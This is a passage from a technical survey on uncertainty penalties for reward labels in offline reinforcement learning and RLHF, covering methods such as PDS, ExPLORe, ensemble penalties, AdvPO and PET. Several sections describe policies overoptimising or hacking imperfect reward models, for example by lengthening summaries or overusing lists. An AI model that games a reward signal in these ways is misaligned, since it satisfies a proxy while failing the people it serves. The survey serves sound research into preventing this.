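where r_max is the largest possible reward, d is the number of features and N₀ is the number of labelled transitions. The lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give to φ is the predicted reward minus the error bound Γ from the previous section. Rewards in this setting can't be negative, so the label is

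max(φ·θ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two stacking methods each have their own feature. Method A has 99 scores averaging 0.8, and method B has a single score of 0.9. With ν = 1 and δ = 0.1, α is about 4.5. A's predicted reward is 0.79 and its penalty is 0.45, so its label is 0.34. Ridge regression shrinks B's predicted reward to 0.45, and its penalty is 3.2, so its label is clipped to zero. For behaviour with few labels, the theoretical penalty gives the same result as UDS.

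For neural networks, Hu and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with an ensemble of ten predictors and use the label max(μ − kσ, 0), where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the ensemble's predictions. Setting k to zero gives plain prediction when predictions are not negative, and a very large k makes the label zero. The version in their experiments starts from the lowest of the ten predictions instead of μ, which is already about 1.5σ below the mean, and then subtracts kσ. It sets k from the difference in mean reward between the labelled and unlabelled data.

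### What the unlabelled data can improve

Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

(2c·r_max/(1 − γ)²) · √(d³ζ₁/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + (4r_max/(1 − γ)) · √(d²ζ₂/(N₀C₀)).

N₁ is the number of unlabelled transitions, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well the labelled and unlabelled data cover the best policy's behaviour. The symbol c is a constant, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are logarithmic factors. The left term comes from errors about how actions change the situation, and both datasets reduce it. The right term comes from errors about reward and does not contain N₁.

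If the 50 scored and 5,000 unscored recordings have equal coverage, adding the unscored ones cuts the left term to about a tenth of its size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the right term takes about four times as many scores. With unlimited unlabelled data, the developer would know exactly how actions change the situation, and only a bandit problem with uncertain rewards would remain. Unlabelled data help most in long tasks, because the left term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the right term grows only linearly with 1/(1 − γ).

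The proof assumes that no label exceeds the true reward. The offline algorithm already subtracts a penalty for its uncertainty about transitions, but that penalty doesn't cover errors in the labels. If a label from plain prediction is too high, the algorithm's value estimates may no longer be lower bounds, and the guarantee fails.

Zero labels satisfy this condition, but Hu and colleagues show that the average error of these labels equals the unlabelled share of the data times the average reward in the unlabelled data. If the unscored recordings average 0.6, the error is about 0.59, and it doesn't shrink as both datasets grow in the same proportion. A large label error doesn't always mean a large loss, though. When the expert scores one in ten recordings of every method, the labels are far too low, but the methods are still ranked correctly.

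Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend PDS to rewards that are not linear in a short list of features. They use a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two pairs of situation and action are. The label for a new pair z is

k(z)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y − (β/√ν) · √(k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k(z)),

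or zero if this is negative. Here y contains the known rewards, k(z) contains the similarities between z and each labelled pair, and K contains the similarities among the labelled pairs. The square root is large when z resembles none of the labelled pairs, and β plays the role of α.

For kernels equivalent to d features, their bound also has two terms. For tasks of H steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the reward term is of order H√(d/N) for N labelled episodes, and the transition term is of order H^(5/2)√(d/M) for M unlabelled episodes. The bound assumes that the data cover every direction in feature space, which is more than PDS needs. Lai and colleagues show that this assumption can't hold for kernels with infinitely many features, including the one in their experiments. Results with that kernel still closely followed the predicted inverse-square-root pattern in a small artificial task.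 On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the kernel generally did better than linear, quadratic and cubic features with up to 500 unlabelled episodes. These tests compare ways of representing behaviour and don't measure how much the penalty itself helps.

### How penalised labels perform

Hu and colleagues tested PDS on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They used 50 labelled episodes (about 50,000 transitions) and at least 100,000 unlabelled transitions. Every method used the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, so only the labels differed. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows means and standard deviations (±) over five runs with 100,000 unlabelled transitions.

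| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero labels | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 84.7 ± 10.8 | 92.3 ± 9.8 | 40.1 ± 4.5 |
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 ± 3.8 | 27.9 ± 15.1 | 42.7 ± 9.8 | 18.1 ± 5.9 |
| Hopper | medium | medium | 58.7 ± 1.5 | 64.8 ± 3.2 | 73.9 ± 8.4 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 95.3 ± 2.3 | 101.4 ± 3.2 | 15.8 ± 1.3 |
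| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 ± 13.1 | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 10.0 | 22.6 ± 1.2 |

When the labelled data are random and the unlabelled data are from an expert, zero labels give the random behaviour higher rewards than the expert behaviour, and the policy fails. Plain prediction does well here, and on Hopper the gap between it and PDS is smaller than the variation between runs. When the expert data are labelled and the random data are not, the predictor has to estimate rewards for behaviour unlike any in its training data. Plain prediction then does badly, and on Hopper zero labels do better than PDS.

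That last result is less certain than it looks, because in an appendix Hu and colleagues report 61.5 for PDS on the same Hopper combination, which would put it ahead of zero labels. They also report 77.6 instead of 39.5 for the matching Walker2d case. The appendix also tests whether PDS does better only because it uses ten networks. Plain prediction with ten networks scored 39.4 on Hopper and 18.9 on Walker2d, so averaging predictors doesn't explain the advantage of PDS in these cases. Larger networks and shorter training didn't close the gap either.

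Puzzlingly, PDS scores higher than the true rewards in every row of the table. When the random data are unlabelled, low labels may help by pushing the policy towards the expert data. This can't explain the opposite case, where the expert data are unlabelled and low labels should hurt, but PDS still scores 92.3 on Hopper against 40.1 with true rewards. Final scores in these tests evidently depend on how the labels interact with the offline algorithm as well as on their accuracy.

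Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, zero labels scored 95.9 on Hopper in their tests, compared with 4.3 in Hu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled and one million unlabelled transitions, so about 99% of their data came from the expert, and they trained with conservative Q-learning, which keeps a policy close to its data. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a third of the data was random and the offline algorithm was different. Zero labels therefore do not always fail when the labelled data is random and the unlabelled data comes from an expert.

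Hu and colleagues also tested four tasks that share unlabelled data: opening and closing a door and a drawer in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The average scores were 57.2 for zero labels, 105.5 for plain prediction and 119.1 for PDS, against 113.0 with true rewards. Almost all of PDS's advantage over plain prediction came from opening the drawer, where it scored 153.8 against 102.6. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored within four points of each other.

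The maze tests of PDS used data from other goals as the unlabelled set. On the dataset where PDS did best, it scored 53.2, compared with 20.2 for plain prediction and 33.3 for giving zero labels to selected transitions. On the other three datasets, the zero-label method with selection came within two points of PDS or beat it, so choosing which unlabelled data to use can matter as much as penalising the labels.

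### Later pessimistic methods

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalises only the reward, then runs a standard algorithm without adjusting for uncertainty about transitions. The method is motivated by deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain. The device records neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds. The device also has little computing power, which favours a simple method.

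Their method needs each reward bound to hold individually with the stated probability, whereas the guarantees in the previous section need all the bounds to hold at once. In return, the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover the behaviour of every policy, although the labelled data alone need cover only the best policy. In a test on a three-by-three grid, penalised labels clearly beat plain ones when the labelled data came mostly from the best policy. The advantage shrank as the labelled data came closer to random exploration. A version given the exact effects of actions did only slightly better, and its lead quickly disappeared as unlabelled data accumulated.

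Another approach discards uncertain labels instead of lowering them. *LEASE* (2024) trains on comparisons between episodes and generates extra preference labels with its own predictor. It keeps a generated label only if the prediction is confident and the predictions of an ensemble agree. This removes many wrong labels but can narrow the range of behaviour in the training data.

If the expert is available for a few more scores, the developer can reduce the reward term directly. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use the PDS label and ask which recorded transitions to score next. They prove a bound in which the part that depends on labels is

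(2α/(1 − γ)) · √(average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over the best policy's behaviour).

The most useful scores therefore reduce uncertainty about what the best policy would do, and scoring an uncertain transition that no good policy would reach helps little. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, uses the current policy's value estimates instead. It selects uncertain transitions from which the robot can reach situations that currently look valuable. After each new score, it refits the predictor and retrains the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that SURE performs nearly as well with few labels as with a fully labelled dataset. It selects transitions only from existing recordings, so it can't obtain scores for behaviour that none of them shows.

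### Inflated labels for an agent that can act

PDS cannot check its labels, but an agent that is still acting can go to the place with the uncertain label and collect its true reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*. Their method, ExPLORe, labels old data with upper confidence bounds instead of lower ones.

The agent starts with recordings that have no rewards at all, and learns about reward only from its own actions. At each step, ExPLORe does the following:

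1. The agent acts, and the method stores the transition with its true reward.
2. The method updates a reward predictor and a measure of novelty.
3. It labels the old transitions with predicted reward plus novelty.
4. It trains the policy on a mixture of old and new transitions, half from each.

The novelty measure is random network distillation, which uses two randomly initialised neural networks. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on the transitions the agent experiences. The squared difference between their outputs becomes small for familiar transitions and tends to remain large for unfamiliar ones. This difference replaces kσ, but with no stated probability that the resulting label is above the true reward.

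Suppose an agent in a maze has explored only its starting room. An ordinary novelty bonus applies to the agent's own experience, so it can reward only places the agent has already reached, and exploration spreads outward from their edge. The old recordings also contain corridors and rooms the agent has never visited, and ExPLORe gives these high reward labels. Because the recordings show which actions lead from one place to the next, training can pass the value of a distant room back along the corridor to the agent's current position, and the agent learns to head for that room.

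When the true reward arrives, it corrects the label, and the agent either keeps returning to the goal or heads for another part of the maze.

Plain prediction gives an agent no such direction before its first success. In the maze task, the reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. An agent that has seen only −1 will train its predictor to give about −1 to everything, which is almost the same as labelling all the old transitions with the minimum reward. Plain labels may therefore give the agent no reason to visit the places that would improve the predictor.

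### How inflated labels perform

Li and colleagues tested ExPLORe on six maze tasks, three tasks for a simulated hand, and three image-based tasks for a simulated robot arm. They compared it with plain prediction, minimum-reward labels, a novelty bonus on new experience alone, and the same learning algorithm given the true rewards for the old data.

In the mazes, ExPLORe nearly matched the version with true rewards, while plain prediction did poorly. To check that exploration was the reason, Li and colleagues divided each maze into squares and counted how many the agent had visited. ExPLORe covered far more of the maze than plain prediction. A novelty bonus on new experience alone also led to wide exploration, but much more slowly. The result also held with another learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, where no run on the medium-sized mazes succeeded without the novelty term on old data.

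The hand had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball, and the old data included expert demonstrations of these tasks. Plain prediction was enough for all three. On the ball task, the reward predictor overfitted to the agent's recent experience, and learning succeeded only when Li and colleagues reset the predictor every 1,000 steps. With these resets, even plain prediction made the agent explore, perhaps because a newly reset network makes erratic predictions that work somewhat like a novelty bonus.

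The image-based tasks had two stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking out an object. The old data showed the stages only separately, so the agent had to get through the first stage without reward. ExPLORe clearly beat plain prediction but fell further behind the version with true rewards than it did in the mazes. ExPLORe learned faster when its reward and novelty networks started from an image encoder pre-trained on the old data. Plain prediction failed on almost all of these tasks even with the same encoder.

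ExPLORe's advantage over other methods depends on the old data. In an early test with 100 times as many episodes for the image-based tasks, a method that began by imitating the old data nearly matched the version with true rewards, and ExPLORe had no meaningful advantage over it. An agent may not need inflated labels to find the reward when it has many good demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also removed data for one large maze. When they kept only a random 1% of the transitions, ExPLORe still largely matched the version with true rewards. When they removed every movement up or to the right, the directions that led towards the goal, ExPLORe still performed well, but the version with true rewards failed. The remaining data contained no route to the goal, so the agent had to discover the missing movements itself, and the inflated labels encouraged it to try them.

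ExPLORe never succeeded when all transitions near the goal were removed from the old data. It inflates labels only on old data, so nothing drew the agent to the missing region. Adding a novelty bonus to the agent's new experience fixed this. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) builds on this combination. It applies ExPLORe's optimistic labels to skills, which are learned sequences of several actions, and adds the novelty bonus to both old and new data.

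## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with an uncertainty penalty

PDS penalises labels on existing recordings. In RLHF, the policy writes new answers throughout training, so the developer has to compute a penalty for each answer as it appears. Training also pushes the policy towards any overrated answers whose uncertainty the penalty underestimates, which makes RLHF a harder test of the spread σ than a fixed dataset.

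### Ensemble rules

Coste and colleagues score each answer with m reward models, R₁ to R_m, and compare three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean, μ = (R₁ + … + R_m)/m
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the m scores
- the mean minus a variance penalty, μ − λσ², where σ² is the average of (R_i − μ)²

The table applies these rules to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
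|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 3.7 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

In a choice between A and B, the mean selects B, because one score of 3.7 outweighs four low ones. The minimum and the penalised mean both select A. The minimum has no weight to tune, and it avoids an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't share it. However, it also rejects a good answer that a single model underrates. All three rules prefer C to A and B, because the models agree about C and the penalty doesn't lower its score.

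If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2σ below the mean, so taking the minimum is similar to using a lower confidence bound with k = 1.2. The variance penalty λσ² equals kσ with k = λσ, so it is smaller than a fixed multiple of σ when the models nearly agree and larger when they disagree strongly.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules by treating the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true rewards, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and each ensemble consisted of five smaller models trained on these labels. In half of the tests, the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

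In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

The other tests used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, which changes the policy in small steps. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score.

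The models' disagreement during PPO helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between the models was much higher from the start. It then grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy moved towards answers on which the models disagreed.

### Measuring uncertainty from a baseline answer

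Comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each model's scores for a prompt, and this can make the minimum over the ensemble meaningless. If one of five models happens to score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, and the ensemble will rank answers as that model alone would. Different constants can also distort the variance. They don't change how the mean ranks answers, because averaging them adds the same amount to every answer's score.

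Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small multiple of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² to the training loss. This term pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, which keeps the rewards from all the models at roughly the same level.

A more direct solution is to measure uncertainty about the difference between an answer and a baseline. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this with pessimistic maximum likelihood. They assume that the reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists known features of a prompt and answer and θ contains unknown weights. The method has four steps:

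1. Find the weights θ̂ that make the n recorded preferences most likely.
2. Compute Σ, the average over the compared pairs of (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ, where φ_a and φ_b are the features of the two answers.
3. Form a confidence ellipsoid, as in PDS, from all the weights θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + νI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².
4. Choose the policy whose advantage over a baseline v is highest under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid.

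If g is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus v, this worst-case advantage is

θ̂·g − f · √(gᵀ(Σ + νI)⁻¹g).

The formula resembles the PDS label, but here the matrix contains differences between answers, because a comparison provides no other information. The size of f is of order

√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + νB²),

where d is the number of features and B is the largest allowed length of θ. The number γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 1, then 1/γ is about 5, and if they can reach 3, it is about 22. When one answer is far better than another, people almost always prefer it, and the comparison says little about the exact gap.

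Zhu and colleagues show why the baseline matters using two answers to one prompt, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The shared 1 represents the absolute level of reward, and the answers differ only in the other feature. With ν = 0.01 and no baseline, the square root in the formula is 10.05 for (1, 1) and 10.00 for (1, 0). Almost all of this is uncertainty about the level, and it grows without limit as ν approaches zero. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the square root is 0.995 for (1, 1) and zero for (1, 0). The policy then chooses (1, 1) only if its predicted reward exceeds the baseline's by more than about f. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

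They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's loss is at most a constant times f times the square root evaluated at the best policy. They also construct a problem with four possible answers in which the greedy choice loses at least 0.1 on average for any number n of comparisons above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee also holds when people rank several answers at once, whether the developer fits the reward model to the whole ranking or splits the ranking into pairs. All these results assume fixed features. Reward models in practice are neural networks that learn their own features, so a practical version needs an approximation.

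### Diverse low-rank adapters

An ensemble of five large reward models needs about five times the memory of one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the memory needed. LoRA keeps a network's large weight matrices fixed, adds to each the product BA of two much smaller matrices, and trains only A and B. All the members of the ensemble share one network, and each has its own A and B. In the two reward models that Zhai and colleagues used, these small matrices contained 4.5% and 1.3% of the parameters.

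Members that share so much tend to give similar scores. The method, called UP-RLHF, therefore stacks the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and adds a training term that favors a high ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members each have one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles.

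The policy then maximises

μ − β₂(σ − σ̄),

where σ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and σ̄ is its average over the answers so far. A separate term keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Subtracting σ̄ keeps the average penalty near zero without changing how the penalty ranks answers.

Zhai and colleagues tested UP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and on dialogues with an assistant, again with gold reward models. In the summarisation task, the policy clearly overoptimised when it maximised the ensemble's mean, and the uncertainty penalty eliminated this overoptimisation. The penalised policy had a higher gold score even though its predicted reward was lower. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too strong for good answers that are only slightly unusual.

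The benefit of diversity was less consistent. In the dialogue task, the reward model's accuracy was 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.0% with an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diverse ensemble. In the summarisation task, both ensembles scored 69.7%. The diverse ensemble's spread was more useful because it rose more gradually as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The ordinary ensemble's spread rose sharply up to a KL divergence of about 50, so it was poor at distinguishing good answers from those of overoptimised policies.

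### Pessimism about the policy's average reward

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model instead of an ensemble. A reward model usually turns an answer into a vector e, called an embedding, and multiplies it by the weights in its last layer. They calculate the spread as b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), which has the same form as the PDS penalty, with embeddings in place of known features and M in place of Λ.

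Their training method, AdvPO, looks for the last-layer weights that are worst for the policy as a whole. If g is the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers, the policy maximises

θ̂·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is nearly the objective of pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the reference answers as the baseline. The reference answers can be good answers written by people or samples from the reference policy. One difference is that M adds up the embeddings of single answers instead of the differences between the embeddings of compared answers. M can therefore make the absolute level of reward look well determined when the comparisons give no information about it. Subtracting the embeddings of the reference answers from those of the policy's answers largely fixes this.

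A penalty on the average is milder than a penalty on each answer because errors on different answers can cancel. Suppose the reward model's estimate of how much people value length is uncertain, and the policy's answer is longer than the reference answer for one prompt and shorter by the same amount for another. Penalising each answer separately means assuming that people dislike length when scoring the longer answer and that they like it when scoring the shorter one, which can't both be true. If people value length less than the model predicts, the model overrates the longer answer and underrates the shorter one by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is unaffected. AdvPO then applies no penalty, because the two differences cancel in g.

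The length of the average of several vectors is never greater than their average length, so for the same baseline the penalty on the average is never larger than the average penalty. The two are equal when all the answers differ from the baseline in the same direction by the same amount. AdvPO therefore remains fully pessimistic about a policy that makes every answer longer, a common form of overoptimisation.

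Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences, then had GPT-4 and human judges compare pairs of answers from the resulting policies. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties. The dialogues come from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

| Opponent of AdvPO | Dialogues: won / lost | TL;DR summaries: won / lost |
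|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Last-layer spread, penalty on each answer | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models, penalty on each answer | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| LoRA ensemble, penalty on each answer | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every method it was compared with, but the reference answers account for much of its lead on summaries. A version of AdvPO without them lost to the full version by 17 to 74. The methods that penalise each answer didn't use reference answers, so these comparisons don't show how much the milder penalty helps on its own. The fairest test of pessimism is the comparison with PPO that also used reference answers. AdvPO won that too, but by a smaller margin on summaries.

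The penalty on each answer also worked with the last-layer spread, beating plain PPO by 50 to 30 on summaries and by 33.5 to 27 on dialogues. It also beat the ensemble of three smaller models on both tasks, so one large reward model with a last-layer spread may be a better use of memory than several small ones.

### Weighting and discounting by uncertainty

Uncertainty can also change the price of moving away from the reference policy. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan weight the KL penalty by the variance of each reward estimate. The policy maximises the average of

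μ(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

so making an answer more likely costs more if its reward is uncertain. The solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((μ(x, y) − c(x))/(βσ²(x, y)) − 1),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The paper gives a simpler formula without c(x), in which the probability depends on μ/σ². That version can't be exact, because adding 10 to every reward would change the policy but doesn't change which policy maximises the objective. Close to the reference policy, the objective rises fastest towards answers with the highest μ − βσ², so small changes follow the same rule as Coste and colleagues' variance penalty.

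The main benefit in the paper's tests was lower risk. For each combination of language model and reward source, the researchers trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty did worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the weighted penalty. The variance of the true reward across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, while the mean true reward did not change significantly (0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one).

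In six other combinations, a language model supplied the rewards, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The model gave a range of scores meant to reflect disagreement in a diverse population, so the variance represents differences in human taste, which more labels would not remove. The weighted penalty was also much stronger overall. For example, a range 20 points wide on a scale of 1 to 100 has a variance of about 33, which made the penalty about 33 times its ordinary size. Some of the extra reliability may therefore come from policies changing less.

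Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The method gives an action the score

μ/(1 + λ(aσ_m + bσ_h)),

where μ is the average estimate of the action's long-term value, σ_m is the disagreement between the estimates, σ_h is the disagreement between annotators, and a and b are weights. Singha's experiments use small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators, rather than language models. In the largest grid, the agent could collect a misleading reward of 4 from three traps or reach a goal worth 10. Over the last 100 episodes, the method visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard algorithm.

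The mean reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard algorithm. Singha attributes the low mean to the agent's avoidance of the traps, but reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so the agent seems to have reached it rarely.

Dividing also has a drawback for rewards learned from comparisons, because it lowers positive values but raises negative ones toward zero. An action with an estimated value of −10 would score −5 if uncertainty doubled the denominator, and would look better than an action known to be worth −10. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes positive values. In a reward model trained on comparisons, the sign of a reward depends on an arbitrary constant, so the developer would first have to choose that constant.

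### Training the reward model against a policy

PET, from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, doesn't estimate a spread. It changes the reward model until the answers that the model ranks highest no longer have scores that the human comparisons fail to support. Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt, select an answer from a base policy by best-of-n sampling with the current reward model.
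2. Calculate how much higher this answer scores than an answer from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce this gap while still predicting the human comparisons well.

The reward model minimises

average of (r(best-of-n answer) − r(reference answer)) + w · prediction loss,

where the prediction loss is the usual loss on the comparisons and w sets its importance. Suppose the model gives a high score to summaries that contain exclamation marks, but the comparisons neither favour nor oppose them. Lowering that score reduces the gap at no cost in prediction loss, so PET lowers it. If people clearly preferred such summaries, the prediction loss would rise and the score would stay high.

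Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable, because each keeps changing while the other adapts. PET avoids this by using best-of-n sampling as the policy. This selects whichever of n answers scores highest under the current reward model, so there is no second network to train.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR with models of one billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each policy's summary was better than one written by a person. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won with best-of-n sampling.

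| Number of samples n | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| PET | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

At n = 64, PET raised the win rate against the human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain ranged from 2.6 points at n = 128 to 9.8 points at n = 16, but the policy still lost more often than it won. The starting policy's win rate was 25.6%.

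Xu and colleagues also tested policies on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the model that labelled the data also provides the true score. A PPO policy trained on the PET reward model scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for standard RLHF.

If the reward model can represent the true reward, PET is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons.

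### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble penalty works only if the members disagree where they are wrong. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with standard deviation s and an independent part with standard deviation t. The average of m members then has an error with variance s² + t²/m, but their disagreement depends only on t. If s is 1 and t is 0.1, the members' scores differ by about 0.1 while their average is typically wrong by about 1. Adding members shrinks the independent part of the average's error but not the shared part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

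Evidence from gold-model tests is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared each spread with the gap between predicted and gold reward as PPO trained a policy. The last-layer spread rose as the gap grew. On TL;DR, the disagreement among smaller reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, whether there were three models or five.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each five times on the same labels. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

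The reward models disagreed much more about answers that a policy had optimised. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike. When one picked an answer it had overrated, the others tended to overrate it too, even among the largest models. An ensemble that varies only in fine-tuning, like Coste and colleagues', therefore misses errors that come from pretraining.

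In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, varying the pretraining of an ensemble's reward models helped more than penalizing uncertainty. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using the plain mean of an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning, and 90% using the plain mean of one that varied in pretraining. The differences between ways of combining scores were small, and the mean was usually at or near the top. The minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules had a slight advantage with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

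Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded five kinds of undesirable behaviour:

- Dialogue policies used lists in about half of their answers, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
- TL;DR summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied passages from the original post that were twice as long.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries of news articles.
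- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, just as the five models in the earlier table overrate answer C. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well where the labelled data only slightly favour one answer over another, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

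The choice of judge can also hide shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found less overoptimisation when they evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than with a language model that had never seen those preferences. Using a gold model has a related limitation, because its scores are defined as the true reward. If people dislike very long summaries but the gold model scores them highly, a policy that makes its summaries longer will appear to improve. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues, who used a gold model, reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data.

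Later methods address different causes of shared error. UP-RLHF makes its adapters differ, but they all use one pretrained network, so they can still share its mistakes. The last-layer spread in AdvPO depends on how unusual an answer's embedding is, so it can be large even when several models would agree. AdvPO might still miss the overuse of lists, because the labelled data contain many lists, so a single list is not unusual.

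PET could in principle correct that error. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so lowering the reward for lists should increase the prediction loss only slightly. A bias toward length is harder to correct, because people preferred slightly longer summaries, and a reward model that ignored length would predict their choices less well. PET's higher win rate on summaries is encouraging, but the judge was also a language model and could be biased toward the same styles as the reward model. No method that relies on the same comparisons can correct a bias that the comparisons support, so correcting it requires new labels on the answers the policy now produces.

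## How KL regularisation toward a reference policy relates to an uncertainty penalty

Most of the RLHF methods above keep a KL penalty alongside their uncertainty penalty. Both penalties discourage answers that the predictor may overrate, but the KL penalty is a partial substitute for the uncertainty penalty. It depends on how rare an answer is under the reference policy, which is only a rough guide to how uncertain the predictor is about that answer.

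### Rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty

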